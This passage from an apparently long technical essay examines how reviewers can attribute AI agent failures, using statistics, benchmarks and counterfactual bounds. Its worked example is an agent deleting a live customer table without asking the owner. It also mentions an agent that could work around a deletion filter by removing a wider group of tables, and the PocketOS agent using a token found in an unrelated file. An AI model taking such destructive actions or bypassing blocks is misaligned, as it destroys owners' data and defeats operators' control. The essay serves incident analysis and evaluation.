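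This convention has a large effect on scores. Always naming the last step, without reading the transcript, matches the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures on three sets of runs where omissions are common. GPT-4o read the transcripts and did worse on all three. Mistral Small, a smaller model, matched 5% of the labels on the first set and 41% on the second. After Naagarajan and Streif told it about the convention, it matched 31% and 85%. Much of its error had come from looking for an early root cause when the label marked the point where the agent gave up.

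When Naagarajan and Streif restricted the test to 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the advantage disappeared. The best rule based on position alone scored 44%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Random guessing does well here because the runs are short. The sample is small, but the difference from 96% is large.

The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step varies widely:

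| Test | Agent | Failures checked | Share with a verifiable decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral 24B | 30 | 0% |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | CoderForge 32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

On the same airline tasks, the share was over a third for one agent and zero for another. The share also depends on what counts as out of reach. In the software tests, it is 7.6% if that means the correct repair no longer passes the tests after the run, and 52.4% if it means the reference patch no longer applies to the code. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a failed run contains a decisive step.

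Reading transcripts can still help. Naagarajan and Streif credit several published systems with clear gains over position-based guessing on Who&When, where the labels fall earlier in the run. On the 126 runs that CatchBench uses, always naming the second step scores 26%. That is about as good as the best result in the original Who&When study but well below GPT-5.5's 45%, so the stronger models are getting something from the text.

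For the customer table, the mechanical check would single out the delete command, assuming there is no backup. After that command, the company could no longer have its unused tables removed and its customer table intact. This shows only that somebody could have saved the table until then, not that an agent with an owner check would have. Reviewers are most likely to write that "the agent never asked the owner", but they could attach that omission to any step from the agent's first look at the table to the deletion.

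### Hindsight

Every reader in these studies of decisive steps knew that the run had failed, and so does every post-incident reviewer. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how knowing the outcome affects judgement. Participants read about a little-known historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some had first read that a particular outcome was the true one, and that outcome varied between groups. They generally gave a higher probability to the outcome they had read about and judged the facts that pointed towards it to be more relevant. The effect persisted in further experiments, where Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

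A reviewer who knows that the customer table was live will quickly notice its name in a list of sixty candidates, although nothing may have distinguished it at the time. One precaution is to read successful runs too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* cites a catalogue of agent failures in which missing or faulty verification was also common in successful runs. If the agent also skips the owner check in most of its successful cleanups, the skipped check stands out less as an explanation for this failure.

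Hiding the outcome from the reader is difficult. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral Small to rate how likely it was that each of 660 τ-bench runs had failed. It gave 640 the maximum score, including all 64 that had succeeded. This was one model with one prompt, but the transcripts were part of the problem, because a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one, and the difference is visible only in the database.

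Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. When investigators write that people "should have" done something, they describe an event that didn't happen and leave the one that did unexplained. Dekker wants them to work out why the action made sense to the people, given their goals and what they knew at the time. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to find out what in the prompt, tool results and earlier steps made the deletion a likely next action.

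This is good advice for explaining an incident, but preventing the next one still requires a comparison. Anyone who recommends a clearer ownership record or a slower delete command is claiming that runs would go better with it than without it. Dekker's objection is strongest against alternatives that make sense only to somebody who knows the ending, such as "Don't delete the customer table", since the agent thought that table was unused. The objection is weaker against "Ask the recorded owner before any deletion", which an agent can follow without knowing which tables are live. Reviewers can also count the drawbacks the rule would have had in the many runs that ended well, which are easy to forget in hindsight.

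### What reviewers can establish from a transcript

Reviewers can use a good transcript to establish the order of events without settling any counterfactual. The order can rule out some explanations, but it doesn't prove a cause on its own. For example, if the owner's warning arrived after the delete command had run, the agent can't have ignored the warning when it ran the command.

Reviewers can also establish what information the agent had at each step, provided that the log includes the model's inputs. Many logs contain only its outputs. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. On their own benchmark, a method in which a model searches the log for evidence found the labelled step in 30% of cases with the full record, but in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. In the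 deletion case, reviewers need the exact text the model received just before it issued the delete command. If the ownership record wasn't in that text, perhaps because the system had shortened the conversation, it is wrong to say that the agent disregarded it.

Finally, reviewers can compare the transcript with a written rule. If the agent's instructions required an owner's approval and it deleted the table without it, the agent broke the rule, whatever would have happened otherwise. Reviewers need to check that the transcript would have recorded an approval, because the owner may have given it by phone. A breach matters for blame, but it doesn't show that compliance would have saved the table.

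## Finding out what the logs of many runs identify

A company that uses an agent every day has logs of many runs besides the one that went wrong. Reviewers can often use those logs to settle a rate claim, and occasionally a same-run claim. The main difficulty is that the agent wasn't following the alternative policy when it produced the logs. Using logs made under one policy to estimate how another would perform is usually called off-policy evaluation.

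### A thousand cleanup runs

Suppose the company has logs of 1,000 cleanup runs from the months before the incident. The prompt in those runs let the agent decide whether to ask a table's owner before a deletion, and the agent asked in half of them. Before the incident, the company switched owner checks off and changed nothing else. The agent therefore never asked under the policy in force that day, whereas the alternative policy is to always ask.

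| Task text | Owner check | Runs | Runs with harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't say the database is live | No | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Doesn't say the database is live | Yes | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Says the database is live | No | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Says the database is live | Yes | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| All tasks | No | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| All tasks | Yes | 500 | 36 | 7.2% |

When runs are compared only with others of the same kind, the check lowers the loss rate by 10 percentage points in tasks whose text doesn't say that the database is live, and by 1 point in tasks whose text does. The totals exaggerate this benefit and make it seem that the check prevents about seven in ten losses. The agent mostly checked when the text said that the database was live, and in those tasks it lost few tables even without a check, because the warning made it more careful in other ways.

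The task that led to the incident contained no statement that the database was live, so the review needs the rates of 30% and 20%. The 20% comes from only 100 runs, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rates is about 1 to 19 percentage points. More runs would narrow it. The rest of the deletion case uses both rates as if they were exact, to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Adjustment and importance weighting

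A company that is deciding whether to require checks everywhere needs the effect over all its tasks. Adjustment takes the harm rate in each recorded situation and averages these rates in the proportions in which the situations occur:

P(Y_a = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | a, x) · P(x)

Here a is the action (check or no check), x is the recorded situation, and Y is 1 if the run destroyed a live table. Each kind of task makes up half of the 1,000, so

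no check: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

check: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

The difference is 5.5 points, less than a third of the 17.8 points in the crude comparison.

Reviewers may want to know only about the runs in which the agent skipped the check. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a formula for such a group, which weights each situation by its share of the group. In 80% of the 500 unchecked runs, the task text didn't mention a live database, so the expected harm rate with a check is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%, or 84 harmful runs instead of 125. The difference of 41 is a net figure, so this is still a rate claim and not a same-run claim.

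Importance weighting uses the logged outcomes directly but counts a run more heavily if its actions are likelier under the alternative:

P(Y_B = 1) = E[Y · ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T], where ρₜ = B(aₜ | hₜ) / L(aₜ | hₜ)

L is the policy that produced the logs, B is the alternative, hₜ is the recorded history up to step t, and E is the average over logged runs. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give a proof. In the example only the decision to check differs between the policies. The agent checked in 20% of the tasks that didn't mention a live database and in 80% of those that did, so a checked run has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 or 1/0.8 = 1.25. An unchecked run has a weight of 0, because the alternative never skips the check. The estimate is

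(20 × 5 + 16 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 12%

which is the same as before. The two methods always agree when the situations fall into a few categories and the analyst estimates every probability by counting.

With more detailed situations, the analyst must fit a statistical model of the outcomes or of the agent's action probabilities. A "doubly robust" estimate combines both models and is correct if either one is. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports simulations in which a wrong model of the action probabilities biased the weighted estimate by 0.76 and the doubly robust estimate by only 0.01. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate had the largest bias of the four methods tested.

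Adjustment and weighting depend on the same three conditions:

- Overlap: the logs contain the alternative's actions in situations like the one under review.
- No confounding: nothing outside the record influences both the action and the outcome.
- A recorded outcome: the log shows whether each run ended in harm.

### Actions that the logs lack

Overlap fails most clearly when a proposed guard is new. Suppose the engineers propose that the database hold every deletion for 24 hours. No logged run contains such a hold, so there are no runs from which to estimate the harm rate that the adjustment formula needs. Reviewers also have no record of what this agent does when a tool makes it wait. It might look for another way to delete the table, so they can't be sure that a day's delay would have helped.

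Overlap also fails when two things always occur together. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues studied an agent that fetched a pill from one end of a maze (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2020). The floor was sand whenever the pill was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. When the pill was on the left, the agent went left 99.6% of the time, but it could have been following either the pill or the floor. The researchers had to create the missing combinations by moving the pill at random. After they adjusted for the floor, the agent went left only 53.6% of the time when the pill was on the left, so it had mostly been following the floor.

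Replacing the model causes a less obvious failure. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) points out that a language model's actions are free text, and that one model gives almost no probability to most of what another would write. Gonuguntla switched models 30% of the way through software repair runs. The new model's first command differed from the logged one in about three quarters of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the original model continued. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of switching from existing logs. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success.

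Grouping actions into broader categories can restore overlap. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) sorts each turn of a deployed health coach by the tool it used and the style of its reply. Fewer than 0.3% of the weights exceeded the paper's cap of 50. The paper evaluates policies one turn at a time and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of long-run effects. Grouping actions this way also assumes that the differences within a category don't matter. "Asked the owner" would cover both "May I delete this table, which an application read today?" and "OK to tidy up?", and owners might answer these differently.

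Recording more context makes overlap harder to achieve, because the record predicts the action better. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that if each of two actions has a probability of at least η in every situation, no classifier can predict the action from the context with accuracy above 1 − η. Reviewers can use this result to test for overlap. If a classifier predicts with 99% accuracy whether the agent checked, then in some situations one of the two choices has a probability of 1% or less. In the 1,000 runs, the best guess from the task text is right 80% of the time, so there is ample overlap.

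### Context missing from the log

Doctors often act on what they see or hear without writing it down, and Namkoong and colleagues note that automated policies, too, can depend on features that nobody logs. Suppose that in some tasks that didn't mention a live database, the user attached a list of tables in use, and that the log didn't keep attachments. With the list in front of it, the agent asked owners more often and picked fewer live tables. The 500 runs might then divide like this:

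| | No check | Check |
|---|---|---|
| List attached | 80 runs, 8 harms (10%) | 60 runs, 6 harms (10%) |
| No list | 320 runs, 112 harms (35%) | 40 runs, 14 harms (35%) |
| What the log shows | 400 runs, 120 harms (30%) | 100 runs, 20 harms (20%) |

The check makes no difference in either of the first two rows, yet the log shows 30% against 20%. Logging a million more runs in the same way would not remove this gap. The deletion case assumes that there were no such attachments, but a real review would have to find out whether that is true. Namkoong and colleagues show that if hidden influences affect every decision in a run, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even when each influence is small.

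A model's action depends only on its input and on random sampling, so a complete record of the inputs leaves little room for confounding, an advantage that medical researchers lack. But complete inputs are long and practically unique to each run, so adjusting for all of that text would destroy overlap. Reviewers therefore have to reduce the inputs to a few features, such as whether the task text mentions a live database, and they need a reason to think that nothing they left out affects both the check and the harm.

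Analysts can easily overlook the agent's version. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a set of logs may combine different prompts, decoding settings and versions. If a newer version both checks more often and makes fewer mistakes of other kinds, pooling the logs will make the check appear to have caused the improvement.

The alternative should also affect the outcome only through the agent's actions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves a result of this kind for systems that learn as they act. Logged data identify the effect of a change if overlap holds and the change influences later events only through known action probabilities. If the change also alters the environment in some unknown way, the data don't identify its effect. A compulsory owner check could have a similar problem, because owners asked about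 every table may start approving deletions without reading the questions.

### Harms that are missing or too rare

The log of a run usually ends when the agent reports that it has finished, but an owner may not notice a missing table until a week later. If owners notice sooner when the agent has checked with them about the table, the logs will include a larger share of the harms from runs with that check, and the check will look less effective than it is.

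A company may instead have a language model score each outcome, but these scores can also mislead. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this practice on 4,961 chatbot prompts in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The 95% confidence intervals they computed from raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After they calibrated the scores against a small sample of more reliable labels, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

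Serious harms may be too rare for reviewers to compare policies by counting them. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 30% to 20% requires about 290 runs under each policy. If the same check reduces a much rarer harm from 3 in 10,000 runs to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change requires about 390,000 runs under each policy, and a log of 1,000 runs will probably contain no instance of that harm. Reviewers could count near misses instead, such as delete commands for live tables that another guard stopped. They would then need a reason to believe that near misses turn into harm equally often under both policies.

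### Weights over long runs

Importance weighting has a problem of its own, because it multiplies one ratio for every step. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the 1,000-run example, 100 runs have a weight of 5, 400 have a weight of 1.25 and the other 500 have a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, which is still useful, because the policies differ in only one decision.

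Now suppose that the agent chooses between two commands at every step, and a new prompt slightly changes how often it picks each. The logged policy picks each command half of the time, while the policy under the new prompt picks the first 70% of the time. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 or 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of (1.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 1.16 per step. A thousand logged runs have an effective sample size of about 1,000 divided by the average squared weight.

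| Steps per run | Average squared weight | What 1,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 862 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 227 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 51 |
| 50 | 1,671 | less than 1 |

With 50 steps, more than half of the alternative's runs would contain the first command at least 35 times, but only about 3 in 1,000 logged runs do, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those few runs.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that under mild conditions the variance of the plain method grows exponentially with the length of the run. A variant that weights each result only by the steps before it can reduce the variance, though they construct short examples in which it increases the variance. The variant makes no difference if the log records a harm score only at the end of the run.

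*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses 500 patient records to evaluate a policy in which a language model helps choose treatments. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The researchers had already capped the ratio at each step, which affected 47% of the ratios.

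Analysts can smooth the weights to raise the effective sample size, but a large effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is sound. Landesberg and Narayan raised theirs from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, and the weighted estimates still picked the better of two policies only 47% of the time. The logged model had rarely produced the kind of response typical of the other policies, and reweighting can't supply such responses. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge picked the better policy 94% of the time. A company that still has the agent will usually learn more by running the alternative than by reweighting old logs.

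### Same-run claims that logs can settle

Even perfect estimates of 30% and 20% don't show whether the check would have saved this customer table. But in three circumstances, reviewers can settle a same-run claim without a noise model (an assumption about how one chance event would have turned out under different actions).

1. The alternative would have taken the same actions throughout. Suppose the proposed rule requires an owner's approval only for tables above 10 gigabytes, and the customer table has 2. The rule never applies, so the table would still have been lost. This conclusion is safe if the rule is code inside the delete command. If the rule is a sentence in the prompt, the model has a different input at every step and may act differently even where the rule doesn't apply. Small causes are enough for that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on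 the same task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning were identical, and then the runs diverged.

2. Everything after the departure point is deterministic, and the company saved the state at that point. Suppose the agent wrote a cleanup script and stopped, and the script then deleted the tables. Reviewers can restore the saved database, run the script with an extra line that skips any table read in the past week, and see whether the customer table survives. The likely mistake is to overlook something that varies, such as the clock, or an application that was writing to the database that day. A further call to a model is another risk. Shah observed that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time. But in Gonuguntla's experiments at temperature 0, one model departed from its original commands in over 90% of reruns and another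 in about half.

3. The alternative's harm rate in that situation is exactly 0 or exactly 1. If the agent had had read-only access, the database would have refused every delete command, so the table would have survived. For a rate of 1, imagine an agent that has already emailed a customer list to a stranger, and an alternative that only deletes the sent copy. The leak happens either way. Reviewers go wrong here when they take an exact rate from a finite log. A hundred runs without harm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of up to about 3%. The reason for the 0 has to come from the system's design, and the design may have gaps. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

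Déletang and colleagues extend the deterministic case to whole agents by running them in a simulator that records the random seed, so an analyst can rewind the simulation, change one thing and let it continue. They write that without such a simulator, a counterfactual about one agent has to rely on knowledge of similar agents, and nobody can verify it by experiment.

### Outcomes that vary smoothly

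Some same-run claims about amounts are also identifiable. In the earlier example of lost orders, subtraction recovered the noise because the mechanism is invertible. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) defines an invertible mechanism as one in which, for given causes, each outcome comes from exactly one noise value.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) shows that counterfactuals can be identified even when the noise isn't additive, as long as the noise is independent of the causes and more noise always means a larger outcome, whatever the causes are. The counterfactual outcome then has the same percentile as the actual one. If the loss of 6,500 orders was larger than 90% of losses after a 30-minute delay, the same incident with a 10-minute delay would have produced the 90th-percentile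 loss for 10-minute delays.

The noise has to push the outcome in the same direction under every action. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) shows this with two models. In the first, Y = U. In the second, Y = U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, both models generate the same data. But for a case with X = 1 and Y = y, changing X to −1 gives y in the first model and −y in the second. The coin example, where the result either stayed the same or reversed under an owner check, had the same ambiguity.

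Tan and colleagues show that the direction may change with the circumstances if all models that fit the data agree on how the noise in one circumstance corresponds to the noise in another. The analyst also has to know which variables influence which. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with additive noise, different causal graphs can fit the same data and imply different outcomes for one individual. The time stamps in an agent's log help rule out some graphs, because a later event can't cause an earlier one.

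These results may help reviewers estimate how many orders a shorter delay would have saved, but they don't help determine whether the table would have survived. With a yes-or-no outcome, an invertible mechanism can have only two noise values, one for each outcome. If the noise is independent of the action, the harm rates under the two policies must be equal or add up to 100%. Rates of 30% and 20% meet neither condition, so no such mechanism could have produced them.

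Text has a similar problem because a model picks each token at random, and many values of the random noise produce the same token, so the log doesn't reveal the exact value. Tokens also have no natural order, and neither do tool results such as "approved", "refused" and "timed out", so the assumption that more noise means a larger outcome has no clear meaning for them. Reviewers need a different kind of assumption for these outcomes, such as monotonicity, under which the alternative action never causes a harm that the actual action would have avoided.

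## Bounding the answer for a single decision

When the outcome is yes or no, the two harm rates limit the possible answers to whether an owner check would have saved the customer table, but they can't settle the question. Reviewers want the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the harm would not have occurred under the alternative, given that it did occur under the actual action. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000), derived bounds on PN and proved that tighter ones require more information or stronger assumptions.

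### Two worlds with the same harm rates

Take 100 tasks like the one that led to the incident. Imagine running each of them twice with the same luck, once without an owner check and once with it. Every task then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Table lost with a check | Table kept with a check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table lost without a check** | Lost either way | Saved by the check | 30 |
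| **Table kept without a check** | Lost because of the check | Kept either way | 70 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The harm rates give the totals but not the sizes of the four groups, because nobody sees the same task, with the same luck, both with and without the check. The incident is one of the 30 tasks in the top row, so the probability of necessity is the number of tasks the check would save, divided by 30.

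Only 20 tasks end in a loss with a check, so at most 20 of the 30 can be lost either way. The check therefore saves at least 10, and it can't save more than all 30. Both extremes fit the data:

| Group | Check saves as few as possible | Check saves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lost either way | 20 | 0 |
| Saved by the check | 10 | 30 |
| Lost because of the check | 0 | 20 |
| Kept either way | 70 | 50 |
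| Probability of necessity | 0.33 | 1 |

Each column has 30 losses without a check and 20 with one, so neither logs nor a randomised trial could tell these two worlds apart. With p for the harm rate under the actual action and q for the rate under the alternative, the same reasoning gives

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

The upper bound includes the term (1 − q)/p because the check can't save more tasks than the number that end well with it. The term lowers the bound only if p and q add up to more than 100%. When harms are rarer than that, the upper bound is 1, so harm rates alone can't show that the alternative would probably have failed too.

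If the check left the harm rate at 30%, the bounds would be 0 and 1, so the rates would not narrow the answer for the incident. If the check reduced the harm rate to 0, all 30 tasks would be in the "saved" group and the answer would be 1. Even a rate of 3%, which is still plausible after a hundred harmless runs, would put the lower bound at 0.9.

### When the lower bound passes one half

Reviewers often want to know whether the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The lower bound answers yes when

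(p − q)/p > 1/2, which is the same as p > 2q

So the actual harm rate has to be more than twice the alternative's. In the deletion case it is only one and a half times as high, and the alternative's harm rate would have to be below 15% to meet this condition.

A risk ratio below two doesn't mean that the check would probably have failed, because the probability that it would have worked could still be anywhere from 0.33 to 1 here. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise argues that epidemiological evidence alone doesn't show whether causation is more likely than not when the risk ratio is below two.

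The rule also requires unconfounded rates. In the company's 1,000 logged runs, the crude rates were 25% without a check and 7.2% with one. These rates are confounded because the agent mostly skipped the check in the riskier kind of task, where the text didn't say that the database was live. They give a lower bound of (25 − 7.2)/25 = 0.71, which would wrongly support "more likely than not". When the two kinds of task are separated, the lower bound is 0.33 in the riskier kind (30% without a check against 20% with one) and 0.20 in the other (5% against 4%).

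### Combining logs with an experiment

Reviewers can correct for confounding without knowing its source if they also have an experiment. Suppose the company makes the agent check owners in a random sample of all its tasks and finds a harm rate of 12%. Tian and Pearl give general bounds for this situation. In the terms of the deletion case, they are

lower bound: max(0, [P(harm) − P(harm if made to check)] / P(no check and harm))

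upper bound: min(1, [P(no harm if made to check) − P(check and no harm)] / P(no check and harm))

The "if made to check" terms come from the experiment and the others from the logs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, show why the combination works, and their reasoning takes three steps here:

1. At a rate of 12%, compulsory checks would lead to 120 harmful runs in 1,000 tasks.
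2. The logs contain 36 harmful runs among the tasks in which the agent checked of its own accord. The other 84 must come from the 500 tasks in which it skipped the check.
3. Those 500 tasks actually led to 125 harmful runs. A check would therefore have prevented at least 125 − 84 = 41 of them, and 41/125 is 0.33.

The formula gives the same result, (0.161 − 0.12)/0.125 = 0.33, and the upper bound is 1. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that the experiment has to cover only the alternative. But the logs must come from cases in which the decision was related to the risk as it was in the case under review. The incident doesn't meet that condition because the company had switched owner checks off, so the agent didn't choose to skip one. These bounds therefore apply only to the 125 harmful runs in the logs, and the reviewers still need the rates of 30% and 20% for the customer table.

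If the agent's choice is confounded, neither logs nor an experiment alone can narrow the range of 0 to 1, but the two together may, because the choice gives information about the risk. If the choice is unconfounded, adding logs to an experiment that covers both actions does not change the bounds.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of 0.125. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients chose the drug and 2 of them died, while 1,000 declined it and 28 died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who declined the drug already account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is exactly 1.

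The logic is sound, but the result is sensitive to sampling error. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0. With 1,000 patients in that arm, the standard error of that rate is nearly 4 in 1,000. Bounds computed from agent logs would have the same problem when the harm is rare, because the formula divides a small difference by a small number.

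Before collecting logs, a company can estimate how much they are likely to narrow the range. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, do this for a related quantity, the share of all cases whose outcome depends on the action. In the deletion case, this is the 10 to 30 tasks in 100 that the check saves. In their hypothetical vaccine example, the share is between 0.05 and 0.52 based on a trial alone, and between 0.33 and 0.41 once observational data are added. They find that the expected narrowing is greatest when both rates are near one half. For rates of 30% and 20%, their formulas imply that logs would raise the lower bound by about 0.08 and reduce the upper bound by about 0.04 on average, if every set of logs compatible with the trial is equally likely.

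A company that hasn't run an experiment has to assume a limit on the confounding. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, asks the analyst for the highest and lowest risk that any hidden circumstance could produce. Suppose the reviewers can argue that the harm rate with a check never exceeds 20% in any kind of task. With a check, at most 100 of the 500 unchecked tasks would have ended in harm. A check would therefore have prevented at least 25 of the 125 harmful runs, so the lower bound on the probability that it would have prevented a given one is 0.20. This bound is only as reliable as the argument for the 20% ceiling.

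### Narrowing the bounds with recorded details

Reviewers can also narrow the bounds by sorting runs into groups, calculating the bounds in each group and combining them. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) shows that this requires no additional assumptions about cause and effect. Suppose that the 100 tasks divide evenly by whether the ownership record was up to date:

| Ownership record | Tasks | Losses without a check | Losses with a check | Bounds |
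|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 50 | 15 | 2 | 0.87 to 1 |
| Out of date | 50 | 15 | 18 | 0 to 1 |
| All tasks | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.43 to 1 |

The check saves at least 13 of the 30 lost tables, all 13 in the group with up-to-date records, so the overall lower bound rises from 0.33 to 0.43. If reviewers know that the record in this incident was up to date, they can raise the lower bound on the probability that the check would have saved the customer table to 0.87, but if the record was outdated, the harm rates give no information about whether the check would have saved it.

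An action can be the probable cause of a harm even when it makes that harm rarer on average. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which an action raises the risk from 10% to 40% in half of cases and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Overall, the risk is 25% with the action and 45% without it. But of every 25 harms that follow the action, at least 15 would not have occurred without it, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.6.

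### Monotonicity

In the deletion case, monotonicity means that the check never causes the loss of a table. The agent would then have deleted all 20 of the tables lost with the check even without it, so the check saves exactly 10 of the 30 and the probability of necessity is 0.33. Monotonicity fixes the answer at the lower bound whenever q is no higher than p. Assuming that the check is harmless therefore gives the lowest possible probability that it would have prevented the incident, because any losses it did cause would have to be offset by additional tables that it saved.

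Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. It is false if the alternative has the higher harm rate, as with the tasks with outdated ownership records in the table above. Tian and Pearl add a test for logs in which the agent sometimes took each action. If monotonicity holds, the harm rate in the logs must lie between the rates measured in experiments under the two policies. The company's 1,000 runs pass this test, because their harm rate of 16.1% lies between 12% with compulsory checks and 17.5% with none.

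Passing doesn't confirm the assumption. *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017) notes that experimental data can't refute monotonicity as long as the average effect has the right sign. Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, study a looser version, which says only that the effects in different cases never have opposite signs. If the cases are a sample from a large population, no experimental result can refute even that. If the question concerns only the cases in the experiment, tests do exist, but they rarely work. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects violations at most 12.6% of the time, averaged over violations of similar size. Reviewers therefore have to justify monotonicity from how the alternative works, and for agents the result depends on the kind of change:

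- A filter that only blocks commands satisfies monotonicity at the step where it acts. Either the command goes through as it would have without the filter, or nothing happens. But the agent then reads an error message that it would not otherwise have seen, and it may work around the block. Suppose the filter refuses to delete a harmless backup table, and the agent responds by deleting the whole group of tables that contains it, including a live one. That run would have ended well without the filter. Monotonicity holds for the whole run if the system stops the agent at the first refusal.
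- An owner check blocks some deletions, but it can also encourage others. An agent that would have left a doubtful table alone may ask the owner, receive a careless approval and delete it.
- A changed prompt or a new model gives no guarantee at any step, because it can alter every choice in the run. Some runs that would have ended badly will end well, and others may go the opposite way, even if the average improves.

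Reviewers who can't rule out such losses may still be able to limit them. If the alternative causes a harm in a share c of all tasks, then

PN = (p − q + c)/p

Suppose a filter lowers the harm rate from 30% to 20%. It can cause a loss only in a run where it refuses a command, so reviewers can apply it to the recorded commands of harmless past runs and count the runs with a refusal. If these make up 2% of all tasks, c is at most 2% and the answer lies between 0.33 and 0.40. The count is valid only if the filter does not affect what the agent sees until it refuses a command. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) studies a similar relaxation, in which at least a stated share of cases must follow the assumed order, and reports how the bounds change with that share.

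Watson and Beckers propose a different relaxation for systems with irreducible chance. Their "stochastic monotonicity" requires only that the alternative never raises the probability of harm, whatever the hidden circumstances. Harm could still occur by chance under the alternative. The lower bound stays the same and the upper bound falls, so rates of 30% and 20% give a range of 0.33 to 0.85.

The upper figure comes from a case in which the check matters in only 10 tasks out of 100. In those 10, a loss is certain without the check and impossible with it. In the other 90, the chance of a loss is 22% with or without the check, which adds about 20 losses. Rerunning those 20 tasks with fresh randomness would avoid about 78% of the losses, or 15.6, so the upper figure is (10 + 15.6)/30, or 0.85. This assumption is much easier to defend for an owner check than strict monotonicity, but it can still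 fail, such as when checks raise the risk because the ownership record is out of date. Reviewers who want a single number within the range need a full noise model.

If harm has several grades, even strict monotonicity may leave a range of possible answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with data on a job training programme. Among trained people with a high income, the probability that they would have had no income without the training lies between 0 and 0.68. Monotonicity narrows this to between 0 and 0.17, and further assuming that training raises income by at most one level gives a single answer of 0. A review that distinguishes a temporary loss of data from a permanent one would face the same problem. *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) provides a general method for computing bounds on such questions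 without a full causal diagram.

### Sampling error

So far the two harm rates have counted as exact, but the 30% comes from 400 runs and the 20% from only 100. The bounds inherit that uncertainty. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate it with the delta method, which converts the sampling error of the rates into the sampling error of a formula that uses them. For the lower bound, the standard error is approximately

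(q/p) · √[(1 − p)/(n₁p) + (1 − q)/(n₂q)]

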